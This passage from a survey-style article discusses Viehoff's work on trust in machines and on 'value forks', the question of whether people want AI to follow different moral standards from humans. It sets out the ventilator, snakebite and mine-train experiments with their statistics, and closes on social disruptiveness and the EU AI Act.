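Viehoff makes a related argument from therapeutic trust. Trusting a machine will not make it more trustworthy, but its makers may respond to what users say. If the radiologist tells them that she trusts their system, and does not merely use it, they learn that she holds it to a higher standard. Public distrust could similarly show designers that people expect to be able to judge such products as trustworthy or not. If philosophers persuaded everyone that only humans are trust-apt, designers could dismiss this distrust as a category mistake.

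He does not recommend this in every case. It depends on how much harm a failure would do, how likely the system is to succeed, and whether there is good reason to think such feedback will change how designers work. The last condition is hard to meet. A hospital about to renew a contract can get a supplier's attention, but a single patient probably can't, whatever word she uses.

The argument also counts against the most permissive accounts. If everyone came to mean by "trust" only that they had stopped checking, telling a designer that you trust her product would no longer convey a higher standard. Viehoff therefore sees some reason to favour a moderate account like Nickel's, which allows trust in machines but keeps the idea that they *ought* to serve their purpose. He suggests this very tentatively, and it fits awkwardly with the rest of the article. Nickel places the blame on the designer,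 and Viehoff has already said that in that case the designer must also be the one trusted. He could keep Nickel's expectations about purpose and replace Nickel's treatment of betrayal with his own, but he does not work this out.

For reasons of space and simplicity, Viehoff also sets aside a plural concept of trust, which an anonymous referee had raised. On this view, trust between people requires goodwill or commitment, trust in tools requires only that one has stopped checking, and both are central cases of trust. He agrees that a final assessment would have to consider this option, but he doubts whether one can engineer a concept that has no single function. Yet his own results seem to favour it, since he finds that one camp explains trust in people poorly and the other explains trust in machines poorly. He acknowledges that his case that the two camps really compete depends on explaining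 a concept by necessary and sufficient conditions. He and Bieber had declined to give that kind of definition for trust. A plural concept would also have a drawback, because when the radiologist told a patient that she trusted the system, the patient would have to work out which kind of trust she meant and could easily guess wrong.

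## Whose standards should AI follow? The 2025 papers

AI alignment requires ways of instilling human values in AI systems, but someone must first decide which values to instill. People may want a machine to behave differently than they would want a person to.

Viehoff studied this last possibility with Markus Kneer, who holds the chair in the ethics of AI at the University of Graz. Their paper "The Hard Problem of AI Alignment: Value Forks in Moral Judgment" appeared in June 2025 in the proceedings of FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. In an agent-type value fork, people think an AI system ought to act differently from a human in the same situation. This judgment about what the agent ought to do is separate from how much people blame it afterwards.

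Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it, and one of them would recover a few days sooner. People might think a doctor should choose that patient, because it frees the bed sooner, but that a computer program should draw lots. In that case, training the program on the decisions of excellent doctors would produce the wrong behaviour, however well the training worked.

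According to Chen and Xie's *The Alignment Target Problem* (2026), Kneer and Viehoff found that in decisions about scarce resources, people are more likely to think an agent should put fairness before total welfare if the agent is an AI rather than a human. This contrasts with some earlier experiments, also cited by Chen and Xie, in which people expected AI agents to make more utilitarian choices than humans, meaning choices that do the most good overall. If both findings hold, developers would have to find out what people want for each kind of decision, because making AI systems slightly more or less utilitarian than people across the board wouldn't solve the problem.

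Kneer lectured on the subject in November 2024. In the abstract, part of the University of Graz's *AI alignment and value forks* (2024), he suggested that people's values about what should be done can depend on whether the agent is a human or an AI. He thought this could be a complex problem for alignment in several areas of use.

One possible explanation of the fairness result is that people credit a doctor with judgment about her particular patients. A program will make the same kind of choice thousands of times, so they may want it to follow a procedure that gives no patient grounds for complaint. If so, the difference has more to do with scale than with machines, and people might demand the same procedure from a human official who wrote the rules for every hospital in the country.

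### Headaches and snakebites

The contrast between fairness and welfare comes from earlier experiments that were not about AI. In *Are there Irrelevant Utilities?* (2023), Kneer and Viehoff tested whether people would give up a small extra benefit to give everyone facing a serious harm an equal chance of escaping it. Sometimes they would, depending on the size of the extra benefit. In *Partial Aggregation* (2025), Kneer and Viehoff reported three experiments on the wider question of when many small benefits can outweigh a few large ones.

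Health planners often score an option by multiplying the benefit to each patient by the number of patients. On this method, even a very small harm can outweigh a large one if enough people suffer it. If a death counts for 100 and a brief migraine for 0.01, then preventing 10,001 migraines is better than saving a life. Many philosophers find this absurd, yet they agree that one should save a thousand people from paraplegia before saving one from death. "Partial aggregation" is the view that lesser harms add up only when they are serious enough compared with the greatest harm on the other side. On this view, enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, but no number of migraines can.

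In the first experiment, 77 Americans advised a doctor who could afford only one new operating room. The room could treat either ten patients a quarter with acute appendicitis, who would otherwise die, or a larger number with a ganglion cyst, a pea-sized lump on the hand that hurts about once a month. Participants could say how many cyst patients would justify treating them instead, or that no number would. Ninety-four per cent said no number would. When the cyst was replaced with a benign growth that causes constant headaches, 68% said the same.

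Each participant judged six such pairs of conditions. Fifty-eight per cent said for some pairs, but not all, that no number of people with one condition could outweigh a group with the other, as partial aggregation predicts. Only 3% never said this. The other 39% said it every time, but they probably did not all hold a moral theory that supports that answer. More than half of the sample said that no number of people with a bad knee could outweigh ten with constant headaches, although participants rated these two conditions closest in severity. Some may have disliked putting a number on such things, and the questionnaire gave them an easy way to avoid it.

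The second experiment is closest to the later work on AI. In it, Sally is in the jungle with one dose of antidote, and two women on different paths are dying of cobra bites. She can save Ms Smith, or she can save Ms Jones and also give Mr Jones an aspirin for a headache that would pass on its own in half an hour. Saving Ms Jones does slightly more good, while tossing a coin gives both women the same chance. Of the people who read this version, 55.2% said Sally should toss a coin. Others read a version in which, if she saved Ms Jones, she could also protect Mr Jones from a chronic disease that causes a mild headache about once a week. Only 21.6% of them chose the coin, and 66.7% said she should go straight to the Joneses.

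So most people will give up a trivial gain for fairness, but not a moderate one. This is a problem for some recent versions of partial aggregation, according to which the two deaths cancel out and even a passing headache may then break the tie. One could also test for value forks by replacing Sally with a rescue drone and asking whether people want the drone to toss the coin more often than they want her to.

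### The runaway mine train

Benjamin Minhao Chen and Xinyu Xie, of the University of Hong Kong, looked for a fork in a different kind of dilemma. They also compared what people think a machine should do with what they think its designers should program it to do, which earlier studies had neglected. In August 2025 they recruited 1,002 adults in the United States. In the dilemma, a mine train with no brakes is about to crash and kill the four miners on board. Someone can switch it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner working there.

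Each participant read one of four versions and said, yes or no, whether it was permissible to divert the train and whether the agent should do it.

| Whose conduct participants judged | Permissible | Should |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman who can divert the train | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot that can divert it | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The same robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
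| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if a gap at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time by chance (p < 0.05). The overall differences among the four groups meet this threshold on both questions (p = 0.034 for permissibility and p = 0.006 for "should"), but several comparisons between pairs of groups do not.

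On permissibility, mentioning the engineers lowered approval of the robot by 9.2 points (p = 0.029), leaving it 9.3 points below the repairman (p = 0.027). The engineers themselves scored 8.1 points below the robot that appeared without them (p = 0.053) and 8.2 below the repairman (p = 0.050), both borderline results. On the "should" question, the programmed robot scored 10.4 points below the robot that appeared alone (p = 0.008), and the engineers scored 13.4 points below the robot that appeared alone (p = 0.001). The evidence is weaker for the comparisons with the repairman. The programmed robot scored 4.8 points lower than he did, which could easily be chance (p = 0.233), and the engineers scored 7.8 points lower, which is borderline (p = 0.058).

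The best-supported finding is therefore that people are less willing to have a robot sacrifice the one miner once they are reminded that somebody programmed it. People may also hold engineers to a stricter standard than a human at the scene, but the evidence for this is much weaker. There are ten pairwise comparisons, and if a cautious statistician divided the 5% threshold by ten to allow for chance results, only the 13.4-point gap would remain significant.

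Chen and Xie offer two explanations for the effect of mentioning the programmers. Programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a standing rule, and people may object to the rule more than to the single act. Or they may object to handing such a decision to a machine at all, as some participants did when they wrote that a robot should not decide who lives and who dies. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but a version in which the company's managers write the same rule for human repairmen might. If approval fell just as far, the use of a machine would not explain the drop.

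The top two rows of the table, where people found the sacrifice exactly as permissible for the robot as for the repairman, don't necessarily contradict Kneer and Viehoff, because the mine train doesn't force a choice between fairness and welfare in the way that scarce medicine does. The options don't include tossing a coin to give each miner an equal chance, and the moral objection to diverting the train is that it means killing someone. A person could want machines to be especially fair when handing out medicine and have no special view about what machines should do at a railway switch.

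A fork is also less likely to appear when most people already favour saving the greater number. According to Chen and Xie, Kneer and Viehoff had observed that differences between humans and AI were unlikely to emerge in standard dilemmas of this kind. The psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues, who devised the mine train story, found across thirteen studies that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in such cases, though they blamed humans less than robots for doing nothing.

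The lack of a significant difference also does not show that there is none. On the "should" question, the robot was 5.6 points ahead of the repairman (p = 0.143). With about 250 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from two points in the repairman's favour to thirteen in the robot's, so there may be no difference or a fair-sized one. The larger gaps, however, would mean that people held the robot to a more utilitarian standard than the human, the opposite of what Kneer and Viehoff found for scarce resources.

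Chen and Xie started from the idea that value forks might shrink or vanish if people could see the human choices behind a machine's behaviour. But in their results on permissibility, people judged the robot and the repairman alike until the story mentioned the engineers, and then judged them differently. If the same thing happened with scarce medicine, telling people about the programmers might make them insist on fairness even more.

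### Can surveys settle the matter?

Chen and Xie conclude that developers have to choose whether AI should follow the standards people apply to humans, to AI systems, or to those who design AI systems. In the mine train case, the choice would make little difference to a developer who followed the majority, because more than 60% of participants approved of diverting the train in every version. The choice matters more where opinion is closely divided. If 55% of people wanted Sally to toss a coin and 45% wanted a drone to do so, a majority would favour the coin toss for Sally but not for the drone.

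Even then someone would have to decide what to do with the percentages. A developer could make the drone toss a coin every time, 45% of the time, or never, and the survey results don't determine which. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue more generally that pooling people's judgments only moves the weighing of moral considerations elsewhere, often out of sight, and cannot replace it. Whoever chooses the participants, the wording and the rule for counting answers is already making moral decisions, perhaps without noticing.

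The third experiment in Kneer and Viehoff's work on aggregation bears on a theory of Alex Voorhoeve's, which uses the sacrifices people may refuse to make for others to explain which harms count against a death. On his account, if I may refuse to lose a finger to save your life, then enough lost fingers can outweigh a death. About 66% of the 138 participants said that no number of saved fingers could outweigh a life. Yet about 41% of this group also said that the most they would have to give up to rescue someone from a burning building was less than a finger. These two answers are inconsistent on Voorhoeve's theory. Kneer and Viehoff say that this cannot refute him, since his theory is about the correct moral view and laypeople may be wrong about either question.

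They still think surveys matter, for two reasons. Philosophers often defend partial aggregation by appealing to common sense, so it is fair to check whether ordinary people agree with them. And a public health policy needs legitimacy, which depends partly on whether citizens can accept its principles. The second reason easily extends to software that a public hospital uses. But acceptance may have to be reasonable to confer legitimacy. Designers would not have to make the software favour patients of the majority's religion, for example, even if most people wanted that.

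Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov are more pessimistic. They consider three methods of alignment: asking large numbers of people, training a model on human ratings of its answers, and training it to follow written principles. According to *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), a notice from their research group, MINT, they argue that where people reasonably disagree, none of these methods gives enough reason to think a controversial answer is correct or enough political legitimacy to impose it. The problem is made worse by a "value fork", where people who agree about what a doctor should do may disagree about whether a machine should do the same.

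A fork also needs justification. The patient who loses the ventilator has the same interest in a fair chance whether software or a doctor decides, so it would be strange to tell her that she was entitled to a lottery only if the software decided. If there is a good reason for the difference, such as the number of patients the software will affect or the difficulty of questioning it afterwards, designers should act on that reason and expect it to apply to some human institutions too. Otherwise, the fork may just be a prejudice about machines. A survey can show that people make the distinction, and their explanations may suggest why, but we need argument to judge whether their reasons are good.

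### Social disruptiveness and the AI Act

Viehoff also co-wrote "A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance" with seven others, published in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in August 2025. Utrecht University lists him seventh, after Marchiori, Hopster and four others. As its subtitle indicates, the article is meant to complement the risk-based approach of the EU's AI Act.

The Act sorts many uses of AI by the danger they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. For chatbots, it mainly requires that people know they are dealing with a machine. Most other uses face few or no duties, though separate rules apply to the makers of general-purpose models.

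Philosophers of technology call a technology socially disruptive when it unsettles relationships, institutions or shared ideas that people have organised part of their lives around. This can happen even when no single use is very risky. For example, software that grades students' essays counts as high-risk under the Act, while a writing assistant that a student uses at home generally does not. If most students use one, teachers can no longer tell from an essay what its author can do, and schools have to reconsider what they mean by a student's own work. A regulator who looked only for injuries and violated rights could miss this change, much as someone reviewing individual wrongs could miss the loss of community that Viehoff described in 2022.

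Disruption is harder to regulate than risk because it is often welcome. The contraceptive pill disrupted family life and sexual morality, but few people would wish a regulator had stopped it for that reason. Officials who assessed AI for disruptiveness would need to decide which changes to resist, often before anyone knew how schools, families or workplaces would adapt. It might therefore be wiser to respond to a finding of high disruptiveness with public debate and monitoring than with a ban.
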